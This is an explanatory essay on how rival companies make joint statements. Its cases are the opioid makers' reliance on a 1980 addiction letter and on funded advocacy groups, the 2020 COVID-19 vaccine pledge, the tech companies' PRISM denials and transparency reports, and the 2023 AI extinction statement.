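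### A five-sentence letter

In January 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, who monitored the side effects of drugs in Boston hospitals, published a letter in the New England Journal of Medicine. They examined the records of 39,946 inpatients, of whom 11,882 had received a narcotic painkiller. They found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, about one for every 3,000 people who received the drugs.

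The five-sentence letter left out how long patients took the drugs and how anyone had checked for addiction. David Juurlink, a drug safety researcher at the University of Toronto, told CBS News that hospital databases of the time were too limited to rule out more cases, including any that doctors discovered after patients went home. The count therefore gave little guidance about the risk of addiction for people who took opioids for years for back pain.

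Many doctors cited it as if it did. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues in Juurlink's group, 2017) found 608 later works that cited the letter. According to Inverse, 439 of them (72%) used it to support the safety of prescribing opioids. The Washington Times (2017) reported that 491 (81%) didn't mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. Some authors claimed far more than Porter and Jick had, and one described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

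The articles all relied on one study, so they added no evidence to it. Readers often overlook this, and a doctor in the late 1990s who read the same claim in many journals could reasonably think that many researchers had tested it. The study also did not cover the patients the claim was about.

The letter was one of two weak papers from the 1980s that supporters of opioids relied on heavily, according to BuzzFeed News' *How 2 Science Papers From The '80s Helped Spark The Opioid Crisis*. The other, published by Russell Portenoy and Kathleen Foley in 1986, described 38 patients.

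This kind of copying can happen without a conspiracy. Most of the authors had probably seen the letter cited elsewhere and not looked it up. But they cited it much more often after Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, in 1996. Juurlink said the letter helped manufacturers convince front-line doctors that addiction was not a concern. In 2007 the maker of OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty to federal charges of misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

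Leung and her colleagues believed that the citations had contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries. More than 183,000 Americans died from prescription opioids between 1999 and 2015. A citation count can't show how many prescriptions the letter caused, though, and doctors also had a good reason to prescribe, since many patients had untreated pain. Jick came to regret how others had used the letter, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*. In 2017 the journal attached a warning to the letter, and Becker, in a BMJ editorial, called this step unprecedented.

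### Competing makers paid the same organisations

In February 2018, Senator Claire McCaskill, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, released *Fueling an Epidemic*, a report by the committee's minority staff on payments by five opioid makers: Purdue, Janssen (a Johnson & Johnson company), Insys, Depomed and Mylan. Between 2012 and 2017 these competitors gave nearly $9 million to 14 patient groups, medical societies and similar organisations. Payments to doctors connected with the groups brought the total to more than $10 million, according to Reuters' *Opioid makers paid millions to advocacy groups*.

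Purdue paid about $4.2 million and Insys about $3.1 million, while Mylan paid about $20,000. All five companies gave money to the American Pain Society, a professional association, for a total of about $963,000. Many of the organisations repeated messages that suited the makers. They issued guidance promoting opioids for chronic pain and lobbied against laws to restrict opioid use.

The payments don't prove that the makers bought these opinions. A doctor who already believed that medicine neglected pain might have joined a pain society, and a drug company would prefer to fund a society that agreed with it. But the funding could mislead people even if every recipient was sincere. It paid for some honest opinions to reach a wide audience, while doctors who worried about addiction had no industry with a similar reason to pay for their conferences and leaflets. As a result, patients heard an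 unrepresentative selection of experts and didn't know who had selected them.

They would have had trouble finding out. Federal law required drug companies to report payments to doctors but not to patient groups, so McCaskill's staff had to ask the companies for the figures.

The Senate figures also start too late to explain how the reassurance spread. Opioid dispensing peaked in 2012, at 81.3 prescriptions per 100 Americans, according to *Understanding pharmaceutical industry coalitions* (Tavares, Wakefield and colleagues, 2026). *Pills and the damage done*, a review of the epidemic, describes what happened earlier. In 1996, as Purdue was launching OxyContin, the American Pain Society urged doctors to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign", to be checked as routinely as blood pressure. In 2007 the American Medical Association used a grant from Purdue to offer training on pain management. At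 all-expenses-paid seminars, supposedly independent specialists and patient charities encouraged doctors to overcome their "opiophobia".

Lawsuits have since made millions of the companies' internal documents public, and researchers have used them to work out how two of these coalitions operated. Janssen started the Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition in 2011. *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans* (Haddock, Elliott and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of its 19 original members were Janssen employees. The coalition prioritized the "epidemic of pain" over the "epidemic of addiction".

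Members of the coalition also wrote a journal article suggesting that civilians could learn from the armed forces' use of long-term opioids. The article acknowledged that Janssen had paid a medical marketing company to help prepare it. One author worked for Janssen and the others were its consultants, yet all declared that they had no conflicts of interest. Even a reader who noticed the acknowledgment would have thought them independent.

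Mallinckrodt, a large maker of generic opioids, set up the Alliance for Balanced Pain Management in 2014, the year it told shareholders it was under federal investigation. The alliance's steering committee included the American Cancer Society, the American Chronic Pain Association and the Partnership for Drug-Free Kids. Tavares and colleagues found that Mallinckrodt planned for member organisations to lend their names to the alliance's publicity and use its messages in their own work. A public relations company hired by Mallinckrodt organised the launch and the website. The alliance treated access to painkillers as a public problem and their misuse as the responsibility of patients and prescribers, which drew attention away from how companies sold the drugs.

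The alliance was a front group, an organisation that looks independent but is funded or steered by an industry. The American Cancer Society was not a front group and had its own reasons to join, since people with cancer often need strong painkillers. That made it more useful to Mallinckrodt than an organisation invented for the purpose. Tavares and colleagues warn that internal documents may describe plans that nobody carried out. They found that Mallinckrodt approved a $25,000 grant to one member society, but found no evidence that the grant was connected with the society's membership of the alliance.

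Purdue's Washington lobbyist ran the Pain Care Forum, where rival drug companies and organisations they funded regularly discussed policy. But the companies had little need to agree on what to say, because each one benefited whenever a doctor became more willing to prescribe opioids. Mallinckrodt even wanted its alliance to show that it was "a different company than other opioid manufacturers". Unlike the tobacco companies, which had signed a joint denial, the opioid makers could leave most of the talking to people patients trusted.

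### What nine vaccine makers promised

By late summer 2020, several COVID-19 vaccines had reached Phase 3, the large final trials in which some volunteers receive the vaccine and others a placebo. President Trump was running for re-election and wanted a vaccine quickly. His administration had set a target of November 1, two days before the election, for approving and distributing one.

Many people doubted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could resist this pressure. In August its commissioner had apologised for overstating how many lives blood plasma from recovered patients would save. At the start of September, the heads of seven drug companies published an open letter about political interference (Dyer, *Covid-19*). By September 4 the Wall Street Journal had seen a draft of a second, more specific statement, according to KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together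 For Safety Pledge*.

The chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi published it on September 8. In the text on Pfizer's website, they made four commitments:

- to make the safety and well-being of vaccinated people their top priority
- to continue to follow high scientific and ethical standards in running trials and manufacturing
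- to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a Phase 3 trial had demonstrated safety and efficacy, with the trial designed and conducted to meet the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA
- to work towards a sufficient supply and range of vaccines, including some suitable for use worldwide

Only the third commitment was specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a company had broken it. The regulator, rival companies and the press would have seen if a company applied without Phase 3 results. The signatories also said they expected the FDA to require large, randomised trials in which neither the volunteers nor the people assessing them knew who had received the vaccine.

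Most of this was already normal practice, and the signatories wrote that the pledge was consistent with existing standards. The pledge was newsworthy because the government might lower those standards. If the White House had pressed the FDA to accept an early application, each company would have had to worry that a rival would apply first. The pledge reduced that worry, since a rival that applied early would have to break a public promise. It was an agreement about conduct as well as speech, and it dealt with the kind of race that Askell and her colleagues describe among AI companies.

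The pledge could hurt some signatories much more than others. CenterWatch's *Drugmakers Pledge Science over Speed in Vaccine Trials* noted that AstraZeneca, Moderna and the partners Pfizer and BioNTech were already in late-stage trials. These companies had the most to lose by waiting. Companies further behind, such as Merck and Sanofi, had no results that would let them apply early, and might benefit if the leaders slowed down.

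The FDA determined how long the leading companies would have to wait. In October it asked for a median of two months of safety monitoring after volunteers' last dose, which made authorisation before the election practically impossible. Pfizer, whose chief executive had hoped for a result by the end of October, applied on November 20. The FDA could have insisted on this without the pledge, so the delay can't be credited to the companies. But they had publicly promised to meet its requirements, which would have made it awkward for any of them to join the White House in calling the extra wait unnecessary.

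Each company kept control of almost everything else. It chose its own vaccine technology and dose, designed its trial, and decided when to analyse the data and how to announce the results. The companies didn't promise to publish their data in a common format, and they set no penalty for breaking the pledge.

The signatories also avoided saying that their vaccines worked. When Merck abandoned its two candidates in January 2021 because they produced weak immune responses, the other signatories had nothing to correct. A joint assurance in September 2020 that COVID-19 vaccines would be safe and effective would have made each company's credibility depend on products that nobody had finished testing.

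### Vaccine polls before and after the pledge

Three American polling organisations asked people in 2020 whether they would get a COVID-19 vaccine. Morning Consult's *A Trend That Worries Health Experts* (2020) reports polling from the days just before the pledge. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Now Divided Over Whether To Get COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reports polling that began on the day the companies published the pledge, and YubaNet (2020) carried a release with later Pew figures. Gallup's *Americans' Readiness to Get COVID-19 Vaccine Falls to 50%* is part of a monthly series.

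| Pollster | Before the pledge | September and October | Late 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | 72% in early April; 51% on September 2–6 | | |
| Pew Research Center | 72% on April 29–May 5 | 51% on September 8–13 | 60% on November 18–29 |
| Gallup | 66% in July; 61% in August | 50% on September 14–27; 58% in October | 63% on November 16–29; 65% from December 15 to January 3 |

Most of the decline came before the pledge. Morning Consult recorded 51% just before it and Pew recorded 51% just after, which suggests that the pledge had no large immediate effect, though the two polls asked different samples different questions. Pew also found that 77% of Americans thought the country was likely to approve a vaccine before its safety and effectiveness were fully understood. The companies had just promised not to seek such an approval, but some respondents may not have heard of the promise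 or may not have believed it.

Gallup's figures fell by 11 points between August and late September and later recovered, but attributing either change to the pledge would be unjustified. Other news could have contributed to the fall. On the day the companies published the pledge, the news site STAT reported that AstraZeneca had paused its trials because a volunteer had become ill. The day before, Trump had said a vaccine could be ready in October. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for vice president, had said she wouldn't take a vaccine on Trump's word alone.

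The differences between the parties suggest that politics mattered a great deal. According to Gallup, Democrats' willingness to be vaccinated fell by 25 points in September, to 53%, then rose to 75% in November. Among Republicans it rose from 37% in August to 49% in September. Both groups could read the pledge, so the pledge alone can't explain why they moved in opposite directions.

The recovery also had several possible causes. Gallup pointed out that the rise to 58% in October came before Pfizer and Moderna announced any results, so something other than good trial news must have started it. The pledge might have helped, but so might the FDA's stricter requirements and the fading prospect of a vaccine before the election. By the November survey, people had also heard that two vaccines were highly effective, and Trump had lost.

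Another difficulty is that Pew asked whether people would get a vaccine if one were available "today". Someone who fully trusted the pledge should have been suspicious of a vaccine on sale in mid-September, because no company had finished a Phase 3 trial. Gallup recognised that answers about a vaccine available "right now" might reflect this, but noted that a CNN poll without a time frame had also found a fall in willingness, from 56% in August to 51% in early October. Only a randomised experiment could have separated the pledge's effect from these other influences.

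### AstraZeneca's 79%

AstraZeneca's later difficulties show that a joint pledge about trials can do little for a company that mishandles its own results. On March 22, 2021, it announced that the vaccine it had developed with the University of Oxford had reduced the rate of symptomatic COVID-19 by 79% compared with a placebo in a trial in the United States, Peru and Chile. AstraZeneca based the figure on 141 cases up to February 17.

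Every large trial of this kind has a data and safety monitoring board, a committee of outside experts who can see the results before the company does. That night, the board wrote to AstraZeneca that the figures the company had released were "already outdated and potentially misleading", according to The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data*. Kahn (2021) reported in *AstraZeneca's U.S. trial results debacle further widens its credibility gap* that the board had seen newer data that put the vaccine's efficacy between 69% and 74%. The government institute sponsoring the trial made the board's concern public within hours.

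In AstraZeneca's defence, it had set the February cut-off in advance, and the board had approved the analysis the previous Friday. The later cases still needed checking, and the company's team had thought they would make little difference, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. But the board had warned the company to make sure of that, and the company didn't mention in its announcement that the figure might change.

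Staff then quickly reviewed 49 more cases. On Thursday AstraZeneca announced a revised figure of 76%, with complete protection against severe disease (University of Oxford, 2021). Chance alone could easily have produced the 3-point change, and the figure for older volunteers rose from 80% to 85%. The published study later gave an overall efficacy of 74%. All of these estimates, including the board's lowest, were far above the FDA's 50% minimum.

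The difference therefore mattered very little to people deciding whether to be vaccinated, but it mattered more in judging whether to believe AstraZeneca, because the company had chosen the higher number when it had reason to expect a lower one. Anthony Fauci, who headed the government institute, called it an "unforced error" that cast doubt on what was probably a very good vaccine. A week later he said he had never questioned the company's data.

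The company had already given people reasons to be wary. In November 2020 it announced an average efficacy of 70% from trials in Britain and Brazil. That average combined 62% among people given two full doses with 90% in a smaller group given half a dose first. Nobody in the half-dose group was over 55, so the 90% figure might not have applied to the people most at risk.

AstraZeneca's head of research called the half dose a "useful mistake", but its chief executive and two Oxford scientists said there had been no mistake. A fuller explanation took weeks to emerge. Oxford and its manufacturer had measured the vaccine's concentration by different methods and got different results, and the British regulator had allowed Oxford to give the smaller dose from that batch. AstraZeneca and Oxford would have been more credible if they had consulted each other before speaking. They were partners describing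 the same event and could check the facts, so they could have agreed on an account without anyone giving up an honest opinion.

Kahn argued that these stumbles had damaged confidence in the vaccine and made people suspect the company of hiding something when reports of blood clots appeared in Europe in March. That is plausible, but people also had good reason to fear the clots. In April, European and British regulators found a possible link between the vaccine and a rare, sometimes fatal form of clotting, though they judged that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed the risks. Several countries had also restricted its use in older people for lack of data. Comparing public confidence before and after March 22 could not separate the effects of the clots and the restrictions from those of the dispute over the 79% figure.

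AstraZeneca hadn't broken the pledge, which didn't cover press releases. It had run a Phase 3 trial and was preparing its application to the FDA. The other signatories also bore little blame. Pfizer and Moderna had tested their vaccines in separate trials, so a person could stop trusting AstraZeneca's numbers and still trust theirs.

### Why the vaccine pledge was easier to check

The vaccine makers signed the pledge in their own names, so anyone could take into account their interest in selling vaccines. The opioid makers' interest was just as strong, but their message often reached patients as advice from a doctor, a charity or a professional society. A patient who asked several of these for a second opinion might have received answers that all depended on the same letter and the same donors.

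Patients couldn't have checked a vaccine trial either. They had to rely on the FDA and the monitoring boards, which had access to the data and could disagree with the companies. One board disagreed with AstraZeneca within a day. Nobody could check the claim that addiction was rare in the same way, because opioid makers hadn't run trials that followed patients with chronic pain long enough to find out. The evidence against the claim built up slowly, as patients became addicted.

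A regulator's involvement doesn't ensure that a company's claims are supported by evidence. When the FDA approved OxyContin in 1995, it allowed a label stating that the drug's slow absorption was "believed to reduce" its potential for abuse, although Purdue had no trial showing this. The FDA official who oversaw the review later went to work for Purdue. The agency checked vaccines more effectively in 2020 because it had published its criteria before the results came in and the trials measured what the companies wanted to claim.

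AI companies could make a similar pledge about some dangers, such as promising not to release a model until an outside laboratory had tested how much it helps people make biological weapons, against a limit the laboratory had set beforehand. Companies with a model almost ready would give up the most, as Pfizer and Moderna did, and each could still publish its own view of how dangerous AI is. But the companies would have to give the laboratory access to unreleased models and let it publish a failing result. A pledge that let each company choose the test and judge its own model would offer the public much less than the vaccine makers' pledge did.

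## Internet companies: the matching PRISM denials and what followed

In June 2013, newspapers accused seven American internet companies of giving intelligence agencies access to their customers' data. The vaccine makers could point to trials that outsiders would check, but federal law barred the internet companies from explaining what they had handed over. Their denials were so similar that many readers suspected the companies were working from a shared script.

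### Seven denials

On June 6, 2013, The Washington Post and The Guardian published slides leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The slides described a secret programme called PRISM, through which the NSA collected emails, chats, photographs and files. One slide, quoted in Fortune's *Apple denies feeding customer secrets to a U.S. spy agency* (2013), described collection "directly from the servers" of Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, Paltalk, AOL, Skype, YouTube and Apple. The accusation covered seven companies, since Microsoft owned Skype and Google owned YouTube.

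All seven responded by the following day. The Next Web's *Facebook, Apple, Google, Microsoft, AOL, PalTalk, Dropbox and Yahoo deny participation* (2013) and OSnews' *Silicon Valley responds to PRISM with coordinated PR campaign* collected their statements, which drew on the same three points.

| Company | Knowledge of PRISM | Access to servers | When it provides data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | "never heard of" it | no "direct access" | agencies need "a court order" |
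| Facebook | "hadn't even heard of" it | no "direct access" | "to the extent required by law" |
| Google | "had not heard of" it | no "direct access", no "back door" | "in accordance with the law" |
| Paltalk | "not heard of" it | no "direct access" | in response to "court orders" |
| AOL | no "knowledge of" it | no "access" | after "formal legal process" |
| Yahoo | not mentioned | no "direct access" | not mentioned |
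| Microsoft | not mentioned | not mentioned | after a "legally binding order" |

The most similar denials were posts that the heads of Google and Facebook published on June 7. Page and Drummond (2013), in *What the ...?*, wrote that Google had not joined any programme that would give the US government "or any other government" direct access to its servers. Mark Zuckerberg soon posted almost the same sentence about Facebook. McMurry, in *Facebook, Google Use Suspiciously Similar Language To Deny Giving NSA Access*, reported speculation that both men had edited the same original text, or that Zuckerberg had worked from Page's post.

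### Why the denials matched

OSnews, a technology site, called the statements a coordinated marketing campaign and said every one made all three points. But its quotation from Yahoo mistakenly included two sentences that The Next Web attributed to Microsoft, which made Yahoo's statement look much more like the others than it was. 9to5Google's *PRISM update* claimed more cautiously that so many companies were unlikely to have used the same phrase by coincidence.

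The companies could have arrived at the phrase "direct access" without an agreement. Danny Sullivan, a journalist who was questioning them that afternoon, traced the sequence in MarTech's *Evolution Of The PRISM Denials*. Google's first statement, out by 3:30 p.m. in California, denied that a "back door" existed and didn't mention direct access. Apple denied giving "direct access" at about four o'clock, after The Guardian had used those words in its accusation. Facebook used the phrase before five, and Yahoo sent Sullivan its version at 5:19, three minutes after he asked. Google didn't use the phrase until the next day.

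Sullivan thought each company was answering the same allegation and, once it had seen a rival's answer, following it. His chronology depends partly on memory, but his explanation fits the evidence better than a shared script does. The companies' statements became more alike as they had time to read one another's, whereas a script would probably have made them alike from the beginning. Microsoft never used the phrase, though it had as much reason as the others to join in.

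Lawyers may also have pushed the companies towards similar wording. Gawker's *Zuckerberg Releases Statement Calling PRISM Charges "Outrageous"* presented collusion as possible but less likely than well-paid attorneys having similar ideas about how to dodge the question. The companies were also all bound by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and *Denials in surveillance program require decoding* (Liedtke, 2013) explained that they could not disclose that they had complied with orders under it. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a listener who suspects a script should give matching statements less weight. The same applies to matching statements from companies under the same gag, because a company that had complied could not set itself apart by saying so.

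### What the denials left out

On June 8, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, published a fact sheet describing PRISM as an internal government computer system (Lawfare, *DNI Statement on "Facts on the Collection of Intelligence"*, 2013). Clapper said the government did not take data from companies' servers unilaterally, but obtained it with the provider's knowledge after sending a written directive.

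The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, later explained the procedure. If the NSA learns that a foreigner abroad is using an email address to plan terrorism, the FBI sends the address to the email provider, which must hand over every message to or from it until the government withdraws the request. A special court approves the general rules for choosing targets but not the individual addresses, and a provider can challenge a directive in that court. By mid-2011, 91% of the internet communications the NSA acquired under this law came through PRISM.

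The companies' shared denials were therefore literally true. Companies had no reason to know the code name of a government computer system, and handing over messages on request is different from letting an agency search the servers. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had seen this possibility at once and told The Daily Beast that every denial could be true without anything in the story being substantively false (*Internet companies deny they're helping the NSA collect user data*). The Post withdrew its claim that the companies had "participated knowingly", according to The Week's *Here are the tech companies denying involvement with the NSA's PRISM program*.

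Readers could still have believed that the NSA got nothing from these companies. KUNC's *Tech Giants Deny Granting NSA 'Direct Access' To Servers* (2013) cites a New York Times report that the companies had negotiated with the government over how to supply data and had cooperated reluctantly. Google and Facebook had discussed building secure online rooms where the government would leave requests and collect the results. A customer worried about surveillance might not care much whether the NSA took the messages or the company handed them over.

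Google had also gone further than the common wording, telling The Next Web that it wasn't participating in PRISM "in any way", or in a similar programme under another name. That is hard to reconcile with the procedure PCLOB described, unless Google used "participating" to mean volunteering. Sullivan had taken such flat denials as a sign that the companies weren't involved, because he expected a company with a secret to say "no comment". He was probably right about how the wording spread but wrong that the companies weren't involved.

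The companies also could not rule out surveillance they didn't know about. In October 2013, The Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were secretly tapping the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. Both companies responded by encrypting that traffic, which made the taps much less useful.

### From denials to figures

On June 11, Google asked for permission to give a fuller answer. In *Asking the U.S. government to allow Google to publish more national security*, Drummond (2013) told the attorney general and the head of the FBI that secrecy about the number of FISA requests was fuelling speculation. He asked to publish totals, which he said would show that Google's compliance fell far short of the claims in the press.

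The government offered a compromise in which a company could publish the combined total of all demands for customer data, including those in ordinary criminal cases, to the nearest thousand. Facebook, Microsoft and Apple accepted within days. Facebook reported that requests in the second half of 2012 had covered between 18,000 and 19,000 accounts, but the public could not tell how many requests involved the NSA rather than police matters such as a missing child. Google refused the offer because it already published its criminal requests separately, and merging the categories would have given its users less information.

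Schneier (2013) noted in *Details of NSA Data Requests from US Corporations* that the first figures were far below the millions that the PRISM slides implied. He asked whether people should believe the figures and, if not, what would convince them.

According to a timeline by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn each filed its own motion, through its own law firm, asking the surveillance court for permission to publish more, and Apple submitted a supporting brief. That July, 22 companies joined civil liberties groups in an open letter, published by the ACLU, asking for the right to report specific numbers. The civil liberties groups usually criticized the companies and had no commercial reason to protect them, so their signatures were better evidence that the request served the public than another company's would have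 been.

The companies dropped their cases on January 27, 2014, after the government agreed to new rules, which U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2014) sets out. A company could choose between two formats:

- Separate figures for FISA orders seeking the content of messages, FISA orders seeking other data, and national security letters, which are FBI demands for customer records that need no judge's approval. Each figure, and the number of accounts or customers affected, had to be in a range of 1,000, starting with 0–999.
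- One combined figure for all national security demands, and another for the accounts they targeted, in ranges of 250.

Companies had to wait six months before publishing FISA figures, or two years if the figures would reveal that the government had begun collecting from a new kind of service. The *Joint Statement by Attorney General Eric Holder and Director of National Intelligence James Clapper* said the government had properly classified the totals until that day. The companies replied with an openly joint statement, Microsoft's *Response to US Government Announcement on Increased Transparency Regarding National Security Orders* (2014), which welcomed the deal and asked Congress for more.

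Because companies reported ranges, one that received 3 orders and one that received 990 would both report 0–999. EFF pointed out that neither format let a company say it had received no national security letters. emptywheel's *Clapper and Holder Remind Us Disclosure Mostly Pertains to Targets* (2014) objected that the figures counted only targets. If the NSA collected one person's messages with 500 correspondents, the company would count one account.

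Even so, the five companies' first reports, published on February 3, showed differences that the matching denials had obscured. In the first half of 2013, orders for content covered at least 30,000 accounts at Yahoo, 15,000 at Microsoft, 9,000 at Google and 5,000 at Facebook. Yahoo and Facebook had both denied giving "direct access", but Yahoo's figure was about six times Facebook's.

Outsiders could also compare these figures with the government's. The four companies' ranges add up to between 59,000 and 63,000 accounts for six months, and PCLOB cites an official estimate of 89,138 people targeted during 2013 under the law behind PRISM. The totals measure different things, since one person can have several accounts and the companies also counted orders under other parts of FISA. They are at least compatible, and they rule out formal government requests for millions of accounts, though not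 secret collection elsewhere, such as the cable taps.

The settlement gave the five companies more freedom to speak, but the government also applied its limits to companies that had not negotiated it. The Justice Department declared that the terms covered "other similarly situated companies". Twitter sued in October 2014 for the right to publish more precise figures, but lost in the trial court in 2020 and on appeal in 2023.

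### Transparency reports today

In 2010, Google published the first transparency report, a regular count of government demands for user data. After Snowden's leaks, the practice spread to most large internet companies and to telephone companies such as Verizon and AT&T.

The reports still reveal things the public would otherwise miss. In November 2026, Reddit disclosed that it had resisted four grand jury subpoenas about users who had criticised US immigration agents (Whittaker, 2026, *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government*). Trujillo (2026), in *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies*, explains that such subpoenas usually become public only when a user challenges one in court or a company reports it.

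National security figures have improved much less. Companies still had to report them in ranges of 250 to 1,000 in December 2025, when Reform Government Surveillance's *RGS Recommendations for 2025 FISA Reauthorization* (2025) asked Congress for narrower ones. The law behind PRISM lapsed on June 12, 2026, but officials can still compel companies to help until March 2027 under a renewal from March 2026. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the court ruling on that renewal was still secret in late November.

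### Reform Government Surveillance

Six months after the denials, most of the same companies spoke together openly. On December 9, 2013, AOL, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo launched a coalition called Reform Government Surveillance with a signed letter to President Obama and Congress. The coalition called for five principles: limits on governments' power to collect data, independent oversight, transparency about demands, the free flow of data across borders, and a way to resolve conflicts between countries' laws. Its *Putting Principles into Action* has since added a sixth, against forcing companies to weaken their encryption.

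Executives of seven of the companies added their own statements, which appear in Microsoft's *Tech Company Coalition Supports Global Surveillance Principles* (2013). Several were frank about their commercial interest. "People won't use technology they don't trust," said Brad Smith, Microsoft's general counsel. Marissa Mayer of Yahoo said the revelations had shaken her users' trust.

The companies had announced that they were acting together and said what they wanted, so nobody needed to study the wording for signs of collusion. The letter was believable as a statement of their position because they could lose foreign customers who feared the NSA. It was much weaker evidence that the companies respected privacy, because its principles restrained only governments and did not limit what Google or Facebook could collect about people to sell advertising.

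Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records in June 2015, a reform the coalition had supported. Civil liberties groups, many legislators and a federal appeals court had also turned against the programme, so the companies deserve only part of the credit.

### Whether trust recovered

There is little evidence that the figures or the coalition restored trust. In a Pew Research Center survey in January 2014, the month of the settlement, 91% of American adults agreed that consumers had lost control over how companies collected and used their personal information. That question covered advertising as well as spying, and the survey came too early to show the effect of the new reports.

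People kept using the services. Facebook had about 1.15 billion monthly users when the PRISM story broke and 1.39 billion at the end of 2014. Smith's warning therefore looks too strong, at least for free services that people's friends also use. Many users may have distrusted Facebook and stayed anyway, so the growth doesn't show that they believed its denial.

In October 2015, the European Union's highest court struck down the main legal arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to American companies. It struck down the replacement in July 2020, finding that the law behind PRISM gave Europeans too little protection. The companies' figures didn't address that objection, because it concerned what the government was allowed to do, however rarely it did it.

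### An open protest and a divided lobby

The internet companies had coordinated more successfully the year before PRISM became public. In January 2012 Congress was considering the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), which would have let courts order search engines and payment companies to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. On January 18, the English Wikipedia replaced its articles with a protest page for 24 hours, Reddit shut down for 12, and Google covered its logo with a black bar and linked to a petition that gathered about 7 million signatures. Two days later, congressional leaders shelved both bills.

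The websites coordinated openly, since the purpose of the protest was to act simultaneously. Anyone could check the protesters' claims against the bills. Google had money at stake, but Wikipedia carried no advertising, and about 1,800 of its volunteers had publicly debated the blackout beforehand. Participants could also choose how far to go. Twitter opposed the bills but stayed online, and its chief executive called shutting down a global business over one country's politics "foolish".

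The protest's success doesn't prove that all its claims were accurate. Days earlier, the bills' main sponsors had said they would drop or reconsider the part engineers most objected to, which would have blocked access to whole internet addresses. Many people who clicked through a protest page would not have known that. Supporters of the bills, such as the film studios, could not reply on the same pages, and the studios' chief lobbyist called the blackout an abuse of power.

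Later in 2012, Google, Facebook, Amazon, eBay and ten other companies founded the Internet Association to represent the industry permanently in Washington. SOPA had threatened nearly all of them, but few later issues would. Two founding members, Expedia and TripAdvisor, had already complained about Google to European competition regulators that spring. When antitrust law became the most important question facing the largest internet companies, the association largely stayed out of it, because any position would have gone against some members' interests.

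They also disagreed about a law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. In March 2021, Zuckerberg proposed that large platforms should get this protection only if they showed that they had systems for removing unlawful content. Facebook could meet this condition more easily than most of its rivals. Microsoft and Uber left the association later that year, and it closed in December.

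The Internet Association had promised to speak for its members collectively before it knew what issues they would have to discuss. Everybody knew whom it represented, so hidden coordination did not cause its failure. The websites that opposed SOPA, by contrast, agreed on one request about two bills and did not have to keep working together afterwards. The companies that sued over PRISM needed to agree only that each should be allowed to publish its own figures.

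## Joint statements and pooled advertising by AI companies, 2023 to July 2026

In May 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a warning together for the first time. The organisers had deliberately kept it vague, and it asked for nothing as specific as the narrow request that the websites opposing SOPA had agreed on.

### Twenty-two words about extinction

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, but few worked at the companies that would have had to stop. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) reported that Altman, of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

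On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, as pandemics and nuclear war are. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, also signed.

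Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted that nobody in Meta's leadership had signed. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. According to Mobile World Live, he had recently written that AI researchers mostly responded to "prophecies of doom" by "face palming". Musk did not sign either, although he had signed the much more demanding letter in March.

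In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the statement was short because the experts shared a general worry but disagreed about particular risks and remedies. He thought listing 30 remedies would dilute the message. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private.

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the sentence came with a preamble more than twice as long. In the preamble, the organisers wrote that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts were worried. Common knowledge means that people know something, know that others know it too, and so on. A researcher who expects colleagues to laugh at talk of extinction may keep quiet even if most of them privately agree, and a public list of names removes that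 fear.

A short statement can do this job well, because the names matter more than the details. It is much weaker evidence about the danger itself, because an executive who put the chance of extinction at 1% and one who put it at 50% could both sign honestly, and many signatories had read the same arguments. Hinton's signature counted for more than most because he had left Google that month to speak freely.

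The statement also did not commit its signatories to anything. Altman at first supported government licensing and had turned against it by 2025, and neither position contradicted the sentence he had signed.

### Anthropic and OpenAI on slowing down

In early June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately raised the possibility of slowing AI development. Both raised it in connection with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little or no human help.

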